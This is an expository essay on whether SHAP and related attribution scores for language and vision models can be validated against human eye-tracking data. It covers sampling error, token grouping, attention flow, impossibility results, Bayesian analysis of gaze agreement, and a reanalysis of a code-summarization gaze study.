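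KernelSHAP, a widely used member of the SHAP family, samples subsets instead of orders, then fits a weighted regression in which each token adds a fixed amount to the score. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues cite a result by Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, that these amounts are exactly the Shapley values if the regression has the right weights and covers all subsets. So the regression works for any game, and the error comes from sampling the subsets. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky seem to misunderstand this when they take the regression to mean that SHAP assumes contributions are linear and only works for some games.

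On one current vision-language model, KernelSHAP took 23 seconds per question with 1,500 subsets and about 3 seconds with 200. The bias scores from the two runs correlated at 0.994 or higher. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also trained a small network, Seq2SHAP, to predict the Shapley values directly. It took 0.13 seconds per question, and its bias scores correlated with those from the 1,500-subset run at about 0.99.

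The scores for individual tokens are noisier than these correlations suggest. To check symmetry, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens (or image regions) whose contributions nearly matched in all 32 subsets they tested per question. Even when KernelSHAP used 1,500 subsets, its scores for the two members of a pair differed on average by about 0.4 standard deviations of all the scores for that question. Some of that gap comes from testing only 32 subsets to find the pairs. Still, rerunning the estimate could easily swap two words with adjacent ranks.

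Researchers save time by treating several tokens as one player. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues do this with neighbouring patches of an image, and hold the answer instructions fixed so that they get no score. Grouping can change the results because the value of a group is generally not the sum of its members' values. Suppose a model splits "surprisingly" into two tokens, and either of these or the word "dull" is enough for a negative classification. Each of the three tokens then gets 1/3. Adding the two halves gives "surprisingly" 2/3, twice as much as "dull". Averaging them, as Li and colleagues do for elements of code, gives it 1/3, the same as "dull". If "surprisingly" is treated as one player from the start, both words get 1/2.

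SHAP's usual method for text arranges the tokens in a tree of nested groups. According to the SHAP documentation, this produces Owen values, which are like Shapley values but average only over orders in which the members of each group are added one after another. In the three-token game, with the halves of "surprisingly" as a group, each half gets 1/4 and "dull" gets 1/2. This method is faster because, with a balanced tree, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of exponentially.

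The method also stops early when it runs out of evaluations. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer*, it often leaves the credit on a whole group, which is reasonable for a stretch of text that belongs together. But an eye tracker can record separate fixation times for the words in that stretch, and a single score for the whole stretch can't be compared with them.

### Scores for generated text

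A classifier makes one prediction for SHAP to explain, but a model that writes a summary produces many tokens, each with its own probability. SHAP therefore computes a score for every pair of an input token and an output token.

The scoring uses teacher forcing. The researcher keeps the output that the model generated from the full input, then gives the model a masked input together with the beginning of that output and records the probability of the next original token. Without teacher forcing, the model would generate a different text for each masked input, leaving no fixed output to score. A single run covers all the output tokens because the model computes a next-token distribution at every position. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, whose experiments use one-word answers, propose the same technique for extending their method to longer answers and estimate that it would add at most a few percent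 to the computation in each run.

Teacher forcing limits what the scores can show. The earlier output tokens are always present, and they may make a later token easy to predict. For example, a model can predict "Union" after "Welsh Rugby" with little information from the article being summarized, so the article's words may get low scores for "Union" even if they determined the choice of topic.

SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* gives an example in which the input is "I know many people who are Russian." and the output to be explained is "They love their vodka!" The table shows scores, in log odds, for four of the eight input tokens. The last two columns sum each token's scores over the output, first with their signs and then as absolute values.

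| Input token | They | love | their | vodka | ! | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | −0.488 | −0.089 | −0.024 | 2.648 | 0.183 | 2.230 | 3.432 |
| . | 0.375 | −0.082 | −0.087 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.458 | 0.796 |
| people | 0.124 | 0.450 | 0.144 | 0.021 | −0.309 | 0.430 | 1.048 |
| I | −0.377 | 0.126 | −0.069 | 0.036 | −0.449 | −0.733 | 1.057 |

A comparison with gaze needs one number per input word, so researchers have to combine each word's values in the table, for example by adding them or by adding their absolute values. "Russian" ranks first by both methods, but "I" ranks last of the eight tokens by the plain sum and second by the sum of absolute values. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is only 0.21. A gaze record could therefore match one ranking well and the other badly, even though both would be "the SHAP scores" for the same sentence.

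By additivity, the plain sum is the token's Shapley value for the total log odds of the output. The sum of absolute values has no such interpretation, and adding it up across tokens no longer gives the change in the model's score. It does suit a comparison with fixation times, though, because neither can be negative. It also counts a word as important when the word strongly lowers the probability of some output token, and a reader may well look at such a word for a long time. Neither choice is wrong, but a study has to report which sum it used.

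### When the model returns only text

According to the SHAP documentation, the TeacherForcing class computes log odds directly from the model when the user supplies a transformer. Some models, however, are available only through a service that returns text without probabilities. For these, the user can supply a function that returns the text, and the class uses a second model, the "similarity model", to approximate the log odds. The Shapley values are then based on this approximation rather than on the original model's own log odds.

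SHAP masks part of the input and passes the masked input to the function, which returns a new text. The class then feeds this new text to the similarity model and computes the log odds that the similarity model assigns to the original output. If the input is an article and the output is a summary, the original summary should be fairly probable when the new summary is nearly the same, and less probable when the new summary is about something else.

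The Shapley values therefore depend on both the model under study, which determines how the text changes, and the similarity model, which determines how much each change counts. They may not reflect changes in the first model's probabilities, because masking a word can make a summary much less likely without changing the text the model generates.

SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* runs both methods on the same summarizer and the same article about Welsh rugby. The summary begins with "New". With the summarizer's own log odds, the article raises the probability of "New" from about 0.2% to 23%, and the highest-scoring passage is about someone "succeeding deposed David Pickering" after an election, which makes sense for a summary about a new chairman. With the similarity method, the probability rises only to about 4%, and the highest-scoring passage is about players who joined a Paris club.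 The two parts of that passage scored close to zero with the log odds (−0.015 and 0.029).

The two runs may also have masked the text differently, because the placeholder was set by hand in the similarity run. The similarity model might therefore not have caused the whole change. On the other hand, the demonstration used the summarizer itself as the similarity model, and somebody studying a closed model would have to use an unrelated one.

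The grouping can also be coarse. In the same output, one passage of 59 tokens has a single score of −0.031, which doesn't show which of its words, if any, affected the summary.

Other software, such as the mllm_shap library, compares whole answers. It turns each generated answer into a vector and measures how close that vector is to the original answer's vector. This avoids the need for log odds, but the Shapley values then measure each word's contribution to the similarity between vectors, so a different way of making the vectors could rank the words differently.

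### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

Some researchers have compared gaze with attention flow rather than with SHAP scores. If attention flow is a Shapley value, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim in the title of their paper, those studies compared gaze directly with Shapley values.

Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention flow in 2020. It treats a transformer as a network of pipes that connect each token position to positions in the layer below, and each pipe's capacity is an attention weight. An algorithm finds the largest total flow the network can carry between the output and the input words. A word's attribution is the amount of flow that passes through it.

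To prove this, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take as players only tokens from the same layer, which have no connections between them. They run the flow algorithm once, on the whole network, and record the flow f_i through each token. They then define v(S) as the total flow through the tokens in S. Blocking one token removes its flow without changing the flow through the others, so token i adds exactly f_i to any set of tokens it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of these contributions, so φ_i = f_i.

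Each step is valid, but the result is nearly trivial. Because the flow is computed only once, the game is additive by construction, and the same argument works for any list of numbers. For any scores s_i, if v(S) is the sum of the scores in S, then each token's Shapley value is its own s_i. For example, if v(S) is the total time that the reader of the film review spent on the words in S, then the five fixation durations are Shapley values and satisfy all four conditions, although they contain no information about any model.

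Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also try to prove that raw attention weights can't be Shapley values. Their proof assumes that when a token is removed, the attention it received is redistributed among the remaining tokens, but they don't make this adjustment for attention flow. If they held the attention weights fixed, as they do for flow, the weights would also be Shapley values. Their proof about leave-one-out scores has a similar problem. In an additive game, such as their own flow game, removing a token always reduces the payoff by exactly its Shapley value, so the two scores are equal.

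The theorem would be informative only if the flow were recomputed for every subset of tokens. In a small invented network, for example, the output position attends equally to two positions in the middle layer, and each of these attends equally to words A and B, so every pipe has a capacity of 0.5. The maximum flow is 1, and all of it can still go through B if A is blocked, or through A if B is blocked. The recomputed game is the same as the "dull" and "boring" game, so each word gets 0.5.

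It is unclear which attributions the original method gives here. With both words present, the algorithm may send all of the flow through A, all of it through B, or any mixture, and the total is 1 every time. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) point out in *Generalized Attention Flow* that the attributions aren't well defined, because the Shapley values of a game are unique and a maximum flow often isn't. They set up the same networks in two equivalent ways, once with the flow running from output to input and once in reverse. The totals agreed, but the attributions differed for every sentence they tried.

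They fix this by adding a penalty that grows without limit as any pipe gets close to empty or full. This leaves exactly one best solution, which by symmetry treats A and B alike in the invented network. They then prove that the new attributions are Shapley values, again by computing the flow once and defining v(S) as the sum of the flows through S. The penalty removes the ambiguity, but with v defined this way, the theorem still holds for any list of numbers.

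Even a recomputed game would measure the wrong quantity, because plain attention flow uses only the attention weights. Two classifiers with identical attention and opposite predictions would get identical attributions. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also offer versions that use gradients of the output, which do depend on the prediction. These versions mostly did better than plain attention flow in their word-removal tests. A correlation between attention flow and gaze is evidence about attention flow and shouldn't be counted as evidence about SHAP.

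### Criticisms of Shapley values as explanations

Other objections apply even to Shapley values that someone has computed exactly, from a game based on the model's real output.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that neither independent nor conditional sampling is satisfactory. Conditional sampling can give credit to inputs that the model ignores, like "San", and independent sampling relies on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) make the common reply that the choice depends on the purpose. Finding out what the model depends on means changing one input while holding the others fixed, which calls for independent sampling. I think this is right for judging faithfulness, but it leaves the problem of unrealistic inputs. Blocking attention to a token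 avoids inserting a misleading word, but a model that wasn't trained with such gaps may still respond oddly to them.

Kumar and colleagues also object that a single number per input hides how inputs work together, as the 0.2 for "good" in "not good" does. One way to address this is to report interactions as well. For two words, the interaction is their joint score minus the scores each would get alone, which here is −0.6 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −1.2. This shows that the combination reverses the sentiment. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues mention a method that computes interactions between words and image patches, but note that masking everything in pairs takes a lot of computation. Interactions would also be harder to compare with gaze, since an eye tracker records time on single words, not pairs.

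Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, which covers every attribution method that satisfies efficiency and additivity, including SHAP. For sufficiently rich classes of models, such as most neural networks, these attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model will respond to certain changes in its input.

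If two models give the same outputs for every masked version of the film review "The plot was surprisingly dull", their Shapley values for that review are identical. Replacing "dull" with "slow" could still make one model more confident that the review is negative and the other less confident. The Shapley values can't be used to predict this difference because they are computed only from masked versions of the original sentence, none of which contain "slow".

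The theorem establishes what can happen, so it doesn't show that SHAP is useless on the models people train. It also doesn't affect the questions that the game does cover, such as how the output changes on average when "dull" is removed. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding what one wants to know about the model and then testing it directly by running the model on suitable inputs. That is good advice for anyone who wants to validate attributions with gaze, because "the model relied on this word" can mean several things that a direct test would distinguish.

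In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) construct classifiers for which Shapley values rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. They call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other inputs are.

An invented classifier for two-word inputs shows how this can happen. The first word is "dull" or "bright", and the second is "plot" or "cast". If the first word is "dull", the classifier outputs 0.6 regardless of the second. It outputs 0.8 for "bright plot" and 0 for "bright cast". To explain the output for "dull plot", we fill each missing position by a coin flip between its two possible words.

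| Words present | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| "dull" | 0.6 |
| "plot" | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.6 |

"Dull" contributes 0.1 if it comes first and −0.1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. "Plot" contributes 0.2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.1. Yet whenever "dull" is present, the output is 0.6 with or without "plot".

The scores correctly describe how the average output changes as the words are revealed. Changing the average is a different kind of importance from guaranteeing an output, and a word can have one without the other. But a person who sees a score of 0 for "dull" will wrongly conclude that the classifier didn't need it.

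Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva later proposed keeping Shapley's formula but changing the value function, so that v(S) is 1 if the words in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. "Dull" then gets 1 and "plot" gets 0, as they should. For a large language model, though, checking a guarantee exactly would mean checking every possible combination of replacements for the missing words, so in practice researchers can only test a sample.

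## What agreement or disagreement could show in principle

Fixations and Shapley values measure different things, so using gaze to check an attribution takes an argument, which usually goes something like this:

1. Gaze marks the words that people rely on.
2. The model relies on the same words.
3. So a correct attribution, which gives high scores to the words the model relies on, should match gaze.

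The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but researchers differ over which premise they take for granted.

Li and colleagues accept premise 1 on the grounds that fixation counts and durations indicate cognitive load. They then test premise 2, which works only if SHAP is faithful. Testing SHAP with gaze would instead require assuming that the model relies on the same words as people. A single correlation can't test both assumptions. When Li and colleagues found no significant relationship, they could only suggest that people and models may reason about code differently, or that SHAP may be a poor measure of what the models focus on. They also suggest looking for methods that align better with human attention, but if researchers choose a method because it matches people, the match is no longer evidence about the model.

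Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021), in *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, compare gaze with gradient saliency, which scores a token by how sensitive the output is to small changes in its vector. They approximate a word's importance to a reader by the effort it takes to process, which makes premise 1 almost true by definition. But this kind of importance includes difficulty and novelty, and it is less obvious that a model should rely on the words people find difficult. They conclude only that saliency could be "cognitively more plausible" than attention weights. This claim is about resemblance to people, so it can be true even if saliency misdescribes the model.

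Jacovi and Goldberg object to assuming premise 2 while evaluating an explanation, since the explanation is supposed to show what the model relies on. Their objection doesn't require either premise to be false.

### Why capable systems might use the same evidence

If a test includes both "The plot was surprisingly dull" and "The plot was surprisingly good", neither a person nor a model can label both correctly without using the last word. The more contrasts like this a task contains, the fewer ways there are to do it well, and the more likely a capable model is to rely on the same words as people. This is the argument for premise 2.

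Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of this idea for neural networks, to explain why networks trained on hard tasks often resemble brains. They consider two minimal networks (ones with no redundant units) that solve a sufficiently hard task. If a linear transformation (plus a constant) converts the first network's final-layer activity into the second's, then, with rare exceptions, individual units in the earlier layers also match up to a change of scale. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and minimal networks is probably inevitable when the task is hard enough.

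This theorem falls well short of establishing premise 2. Yamins and Nayebi say that the assumption of minimal networks still needs testing, and a language model with billions of parameters may well have redundant units. The theorem also concerns internal representations, and a person and a model could represent "dull" in the same way even if the person spends little time on it. The same reasoning predicts little convergence on easy tasks. If most reviews that begin with "The plot was" are negative, labelling them is easy because a model can do it without understanding them.

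Image models provide some evidence against convergence. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared the gradient saliency of 84 models with maps of the regions that players of a game had selected as important for recognizing an object. As models became more accurate, they first matched people better and then worse. DenseNet121, an older model, had the best match, at 38% of the agreement between two groups of people. ConvNeXt, the most accurate model, classified 85.8% of images correctly but reached only 22%, no better than a model with 63% accuracy.

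The newer models may actually use different features, or gradient saliency may describe them less well. We can't tell which from the maps alone, for the same reason that Li and colleagues couldn't for code. Fel and colleagues also found the trade-off in an experiment with partly hidden images, which makes saliency a less likely explanation.

A model can answer correctly without using the evidence a person would use. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, which raised an untrained network's accuracy from 0.1% to 99.96%. The trained version of the same network had 72% accuracy on the original photographs. The case is artificial because Wang and Wang tailored the alterations to the untrained network, but a perfectly faithful explanation of that network's answers would make no sense to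 a person.

### The case for leaving people out

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against evaluating faithfulness with human judgements of an explanation or human-provided correct answers. They reason that an attribution method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Suppose a model calls "The plot was surprisingly dull" positive because it treats "surprisingly" as praise. The model's error doesn't change where readers look, and annotators would still mark "dull", but a faithful explanation has to attribute the mistake to "surprisingly".

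Under a related principle, which Rawal and colleagues call model relativism, the standard for a good explanation should be able to change when the model changes. The film review has only one row of fixation durations, which stays the same if someone replaces the model with one that relies on "The plot was", even though a faithful attribution would have to change.

There is also an ethical objection to selecting attribution methods for their resemblance to gaze. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* argues that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. Selecting methods this way could work against those people, because it favours explanations that look sensible even when the model's reasons were not.

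I think these arguments show that faithfulness can't be defined as a match with gaze. They don't settle whether a match can be indirect evidence of faithfulness when there is separate reason to believe that the model relies on the same words people do.

### Four combinations of model and attribution

How an attribution compares with gaze can depend on whether the attribution is faithful and whether the model relies on the words people use. We can illustrate the four combinations with the film review and two invented models. The first model relies mostly on "dull" and "surprisingly", and its faithful attribution is the row of scores from the original example. The second relies on "The plot was", like the model imagined earlier, and its faithful attribution is 0.20 for "The", 0.25 for "plot", 0.15 for "was", 0.02 for "surprisingly" and 0.03 for "dull". For the unfaithful attribution, we can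 count the letters in each word without running a model.

| Spearman's correlation with the reader's gaze (invented example) | Model relies on "dull" and "surprisingly" | Model relies on "The plot was" |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful attribution | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Letter count (unfaithful) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The faithful attribution for the model that relies on "The plot was" disagrees with gaze, as it should. A researcher who used gaze to choose between the two methods would wrongly choose letter counting for both models.

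Wang and Wang describe the same four combinations, but they expect an unfaithful attribution to score badly when the model is human-like. The letter count shows that such an attribution can also score well. They recognize this problem elsewhere, noting that an edge detector, which ignores the model, would do well on a test of whether an image explanation points at the object.

They also show that such a test can penalize a faithful attribution, using a simple classifier of handwritten digits whose workings they know exactly. They increased the weight of the top-left pixel for every digit, which left the accuracy at 79.51% but made that pixel the largest contributor to each digit's score. The share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lay inside the box around the digit fell from 100% to 0%. This example is weaker than it looks, because raising every digit's score equally doesn't change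 which digit the classifier predicts. A Shapley value based on the usual class probabilities would have given the pixel zero. But "The plot was" does change the second model's verdict, so a faithful attribution based on class probabilities would still include it.

A spurious cue can also match gaze by accident. If a model has learned that films by a certain director get bad reviews, it may rely on the director's name, and readers may dwell on that name because it is long and unfamiliar. A faithful attribution would then agree with gaze, even though readers wouldn't consider the name a reason for the verdict.

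When an attribution disagrees with gaze, the attribution may be wrong, the model may be using different words than readers fixate on, or both. Using different words doesn't necessarily put the model at fault. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) points out that networks reading medical images rely on different features than people do, and that this can help people learn about patterns they don't yet know.

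### How much a match should change our minds

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticize the inference that a model does what people do because it correlates with human data. This inference resembles the gaze argument in reverse. They call it affirming the consequent, because a model that did what people do would produce the correlation, but a different kind of model might too. They compare it to looking at a mantelpiece clock, whose face looks the same whether the mechanism is clockwork or digital.

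A match can still support faithfulness without proving it, if it is more probable when the attribution is faithful than when it isn't. How much more probable depends on the study, as an example with invented probabilities shows.

Suppose that the attribution has a 0.5 probability of being faithful, and that the model has a 0.5 probability of relying on human-like words, independently of whether the attribution is faithful. If both are true, the attribution agrees with gaze with probability 0.9. If the attribution is faithful but the model relies on other words, the probability of agreement is 0.3, since those words may happen to attract long looks. If the attribution is unfaithful, the probability is 0.5, because its scores may still follow word length and frequency, as gaze does. A faithful attribution then agrees with gaze with probability

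0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

and Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the attribution is faithful after we observe agreement:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.545

Agreement barely changes the probability from 0.5. Now suppose the researchers control for word properties, for example by comparing words of similar length and frequency. Accidental agreement becomes rarer, so 0.3 falls to 0.05 and 0.5 to 0.1. The same calculation then gives 0.826. The last row of the table keeps these controls but lowers the probability that the model relies on human-like words to 0.1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of agreement for a faithful attribution divided by the probability for an unfaithful one.

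| Invented example | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Probability of faithfulness after agreement | Probability of faithfulness after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 1.20 | 0.545 | 0.444 |
| Controls for word properties | 4.75 | 0.826 | 0.368 |
| Controls, but human-like word use is unlikely | 1.35 | 0.574 | 0.490 |

Even a well-controlled comparison is nearly useless if the model probably doesn't rely on the words people fixate on. Disagreement is especially uninformative in that case, because we would expect even a faithful attribution to differ from the fixations.

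Agreement with gaze can be evidence that an attribution is unfaithful. Without controls, this happens whenever the probability that the model uses words as humans do is below one third, because an unfaithful attribution is then more likely to match gaze than a faithful one.

The example treats faithfulness as all or nothing, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against. They expect every attribution to lose some information about the model, and would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. The calculation still works if "faithful" means "faithful enough", but the result then applies only to that task or kind of input.

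### The reliability ceiling

Noise limits how closely an attribution can match gaze, even if the underlying quantities agree perfectly. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that isn't noise. Researchers can estimate the reliability of gaze data by dividing the readers into two groups and correlating the groups' average fixation times. They can estimate the reliability of sampled Shapley values by repeating the sampling with different random subsets and comparing the results.

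If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, noise doesn't change the covariance between them on average, but it does increase the variance of each. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of gaze × reliability of attribution)

With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, a true correlation of 1 would appear as √0.48, or about 0.69. This is the reliability ceiling. An observed correlation of 0.45 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.65, which is quite a different result. (The formula is for ordinary correlations and only approximate for rank correlations. A small sample can also exceed the ceiling by chance.)

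Fel and colleagues adjust for noise differently. They divided each model's correlation with people by 0.66, the average correlation between maps from two random halves of their participants. The 38% for DenseNet121 therefore corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. If 0.66 is the reliability of the human maps and the saliency maps contain no noise, the highest possible correlation is √0.66, or 0.81, and DenseNet121 reaches only 31% of it. Their percentage is a reasonable way to compare a model with a second group of people, but it isn't a percentage of the highest possible correlation.

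Low reliability can explain a weak correlation, but it can't make a real positive relationship appear as a zero or negative correlation, except by chance. Gaze can also be reliable without measuring importance. For example, readers consistently spend longer on long words, so the effect of word length counts as reliable variance.

### What an informative comparison needs

A comparison is informative only if agreement is likely when the attribution is faithful and the model relies on the same words as human readers (the 0.9 in the example), and unlikely otherwise (the 0.05 and 0.1). We also need to know how likely the model is to rely on those words.

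The 0.9 stays high only if the person and the model do the same task with the same input. In examples from *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares people and models answering questions about images, people who saw the question first looked at the relevant regions, while people who saw the image first looked all over it. The study compares how spread out gaze and attribution are, not whether they overlap, and describes the result as corroboration "rather than independent validation". Input can also differ in less obvious ways. Hollenstein and Beinborn gave their models one sentence at a time, but their readers had seen the earlier sentences, so a name like "Sherlock Holmes" was familiar to the readers but not to the models.

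The units also have to match, and researchers have to say whether they add or average the token scores of a split word, since that choice alone can change the correlation.

Signed scores also need an explicit rule, because keeping the signs, taking absolute values, and replacing negative scores with zero can each rank the words differently. In "The cast was brilliant but the plot was dull", "brilliant" probably has a negative score for the verdict "negative", so replacing negative scores with zero would tie it with words that had no effect. Each rule has uses, but trying several and reporting only the best match makes accidental agreement more likely.

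Researchers should report the reliability of both measures so readers can tell a weak relationship from one obscured by noise. They should also control for word properties and include a baseline that ignores the model, such as each word's letter count. As their baseline, Fel and colleagues used the average of all the human maps, which tends to highlight the centre of the image. Only 42 of the 84 models matched people's maps for individual images better than this average.

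Independent evidence about the model's strategy has the largest effect. In the controlled version of the example, if a separate experiment establishes that the model relies on human-like words, agreement with gaze raises the probability of faithfulness to 0.9, and disagreement lowers it to 0.1. If the experiment establishes that the model relies on other words, agreement lowers the probability to 0.33.

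Evidence of which words a model relies on has to come from changing the input or the model and observing the effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a specified set of interventions and the model's training has prepared it for those interventions. Once we know which words the model relies on for a given text, we can compare the attribution with them directly, without gaze data. Gaze could help most when the experiments cover only a sample of texts and there is good reason to think that the model treats the remaining texts the same way.

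The comparison also needs a prediction that could fail. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) bases its prediction on a 1999 experiment in which people looked at a picture while listening to a sentence. On hearing "The boy will eat", people looked at the cake before the speaker mentioned it, but "The boy will move" had no such effect. Shankar and colleagues used Integrated Jacobians, not Shapley values, to compute attributions for CLIP, a family of models that score how well a caption fits an image. They predicted that the cake's attribution would exceed the other objects' by more after "eat" than after "move", and that this difference would mostly disappear at the word "cake".

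Across four models and 18 pictures, the difference was 0.267 before the object's name and 0.033 at the name. This is a stricter test than an overall correlation because the picture is the same for both verbs, so the size or prominence of the cake can't explain the result. However, Shankar and colleagues tried several ways of handling negative scores and used the one that worked best, though they report the others. They also excluded a fifth model because it gave the target object a negative score.

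Some studies set out to predict gaze and assume that attributions are a meaningful counterpart to it. Testing whether an attribution is faithful requires a different prediction. For example, researchers could train two versions of a model, one on reviews where "The plot was" predicts the verdict and one on reviews where it doesn't. If experiments confirm that only the first version relies on the phrase, a faithful attribution should match gaze less well for that version, whereas each word's letter count would match gaze equally well for both.

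## Code reading: SHAP scores against programmers' fixations

Most comparisons between programmers and code models use attention weights instead of SHAP scores, or mouse movements and hand-marked words instead of gaze. Li and colleagues used both SHAP scores and gaze, so their study is the most direct test of whether SHAP scores follow programmers' fixations. They found no general relationship. The published figures support that conclusion, but some are less informative than they look.

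### How the comparison worked

The gaze data came from 27 programmers, who each read 24 or 25 Java methods and wrote a short summary of each. This gave 671 trials on 68 methods, or about ten readers per method. Li and colleagues discarded the data for five summaries whose writers had misunderstood the code.

Six model set-ups summarized the same 68 methods. Five were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, StarCoder, Code Llama and NeuralCodeSum (NCS), an early transformer built for this task. The sixth was GPT-3.5 with two human-written summaries in its prompt as examples. All the models date from 2023 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones.

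Li and colleagues parsed each method into a syntax tree and compared gaze with SHAP scores on the pieces of code in that tree, such as a variable name, an operator or a text string. For each piece, they averaged the programmers' fixation counts and durations. For the models, they summed each input token's absolute SHAP scores over all the words of the summary, then averaged these sums over the tokens in the piece. (Keeping the signs gave similar results.) This gave each method eight lists of numbers, two from gaze and six from models, and they computed Spearman's correlation between every pair of lists.

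### The correlations

A correlation counts as significant if unrelated rankings would produce one at least as strong at most 5% of the time. Each pairing of a gaze measure with a model had a significant correlation for at most 22% of the methods (15 of 68). The figure was 85% for pairs of models and 100% for fixation count with fixation duration.

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the significant correlations only.

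| Model set-up | Correlation with fixation duration | Correlation with fixation count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.11 ± 0.41 | 0.01 ± 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 with examples | −0.13 ± 0.42 | −0.24 ± 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.09 ± 0.52 | −0.10 ± 0.48 |
| StarCoder | −0.18 ± 0.48 | −0.31 ± 0.29 |
| Code Llama | −0.18 ± 0.42 | −0.13 ± 0.43 |
| NCS | −0.24 ± 0.40 | −0.33 ± 0.33 |

With the same averaging, the two gaze measures correlated with each other at 0.88, and pairs of models correlated at 0.55 to 0.76. Adding examples to GPT-3.5's prompt made its summaries more like human ones but didn't bring the SHAP scores closer to gaze.

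### What happens when only significant correlations count

To be significant, Spearman's correlation has to reach about 0.49 in either direction in a method with 17 units, and about 0.36 in one with 30. A correlation of 0.1 would be significant only in a method with several hundred units, so weak correlations hardly ever enter the averages.

The significance cut-off removes correlations near zero, so the remaining ones would have a gap in the middle even if the true relationship were the same in every method. Li and colleagues observe that the significant correlations are often near 0.5 or −0.5 and rarely in between, and they infer from this that the relationship varies greatly from method to method. Calculated from the means and standard deviations for fixation duration, the typical size (root mean square) of a significant correlation was between 0.42 and 0.53, depending on the model. Correlations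 of that size are only just significant in methods with about 20 units.

The cut-off also exaggerates weak relationships. If the true correlation were −0.05 in every method and each method had 20 units, about 6% of the methods would reach significance by chance, and their average correlation would be about −0.23. NCS's average is almost exactly that, so the negative averages in the table are poor evidence that models rely on the parts of code that programmers skip. Similarly, StarCoder's two averages, −0.18 and −0.31, differ because each covers a different set of methods, even though duration and count rank the units almost identically.

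The main result holds despite these problems. If the true correlation were 0.3 in every 20-unit method, about a quarter of the methods would reach significance, nearly all with positive correlations, and the significant correlations would average about 0.55. Even a true correlation of 0.1 would produce an average of about 0.39. The highest average in the table is 0.01, so a general positive relationship, even a modest one, is unlikely.

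In some pairings, as many as 15 of the 68 methods were significant, whereas chance alone should make about 5% significant, or three or four. Perhaps gaze and SHAP scores agree in some methods and are inversely related in others. Another possible explanation is that neighbouring units tend to have similar fixation times and similar SHAP scores, so 20 units provide fewer than 20 independent observations and the test gives significant results too often. Li and colleagues could check this by repeatedly shifting one list along the code by a random number of places, which keeps neighbours together but breaks any real match, and counting how often the result is still significant.

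### Is the gaze data too noisy?

Programmers reading the same code differ a lot in where they look. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, compared individual programmers by the share of gaze time they gave each word. Spearman's correlation between programmers was 0.38 and 0.46 in two studies where they summarized Java, and 0.29 in a study where they looked for memory bugs in C.

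If Li and colleagues had compared models with single readers, correlations this low would be a serious problem. But they averaged about ten readers per method, which removes much of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k readers from the correlation r between two of them:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With ten readers and r between 0.29 and 0.46, the reliability is between 0.80 and 0.89. For the SHAP scores, we can use 0.55, the lowest average correlation between two models, as a rough, cautious estimate. The reliability ceiling is then at least √(0.80 × 0.55), or 0.66. This result is approximate because the inputs come from different programmers and, in one case, a different language. Still, a strong underlying match should have been visible through this much noise.

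### Do models summarize better when they match gaze?

Li and colleagues also asked whether a model writes better summaries when its SHAP scores match gaze more closely. They had an expert rate every summary on four criteria, then correlated the ratings with the correlations between SHAP scores and gaze.

| Criterion | Spearman's ρ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.128 | 0.386 |
| Completeness | 0.131 | 0.375 |
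| Conciseness | 0.019 | 0.896 |
| Readability | −0.072 | 0.628 |

None of these is significant, but the test was weak. Li and colleagues again kept only the cases where the human-model correlation was significant, and we can work out how many remained. The usual test statistic for a correlation from n cases is

t = ρ√((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

and the p-value follows from t and n. All four published pairs of ρ and p fit n = 48. Six set-ups and 68 methods give 408 summaries, so the analysis used only about 12% of them.

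With 48 cases, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.4 and will usually miss a smaller one. The data are compatible with correlations from about −0.16 to 0.40, so a moderate link between matching programmers' gaze and writing good summaries could exist.

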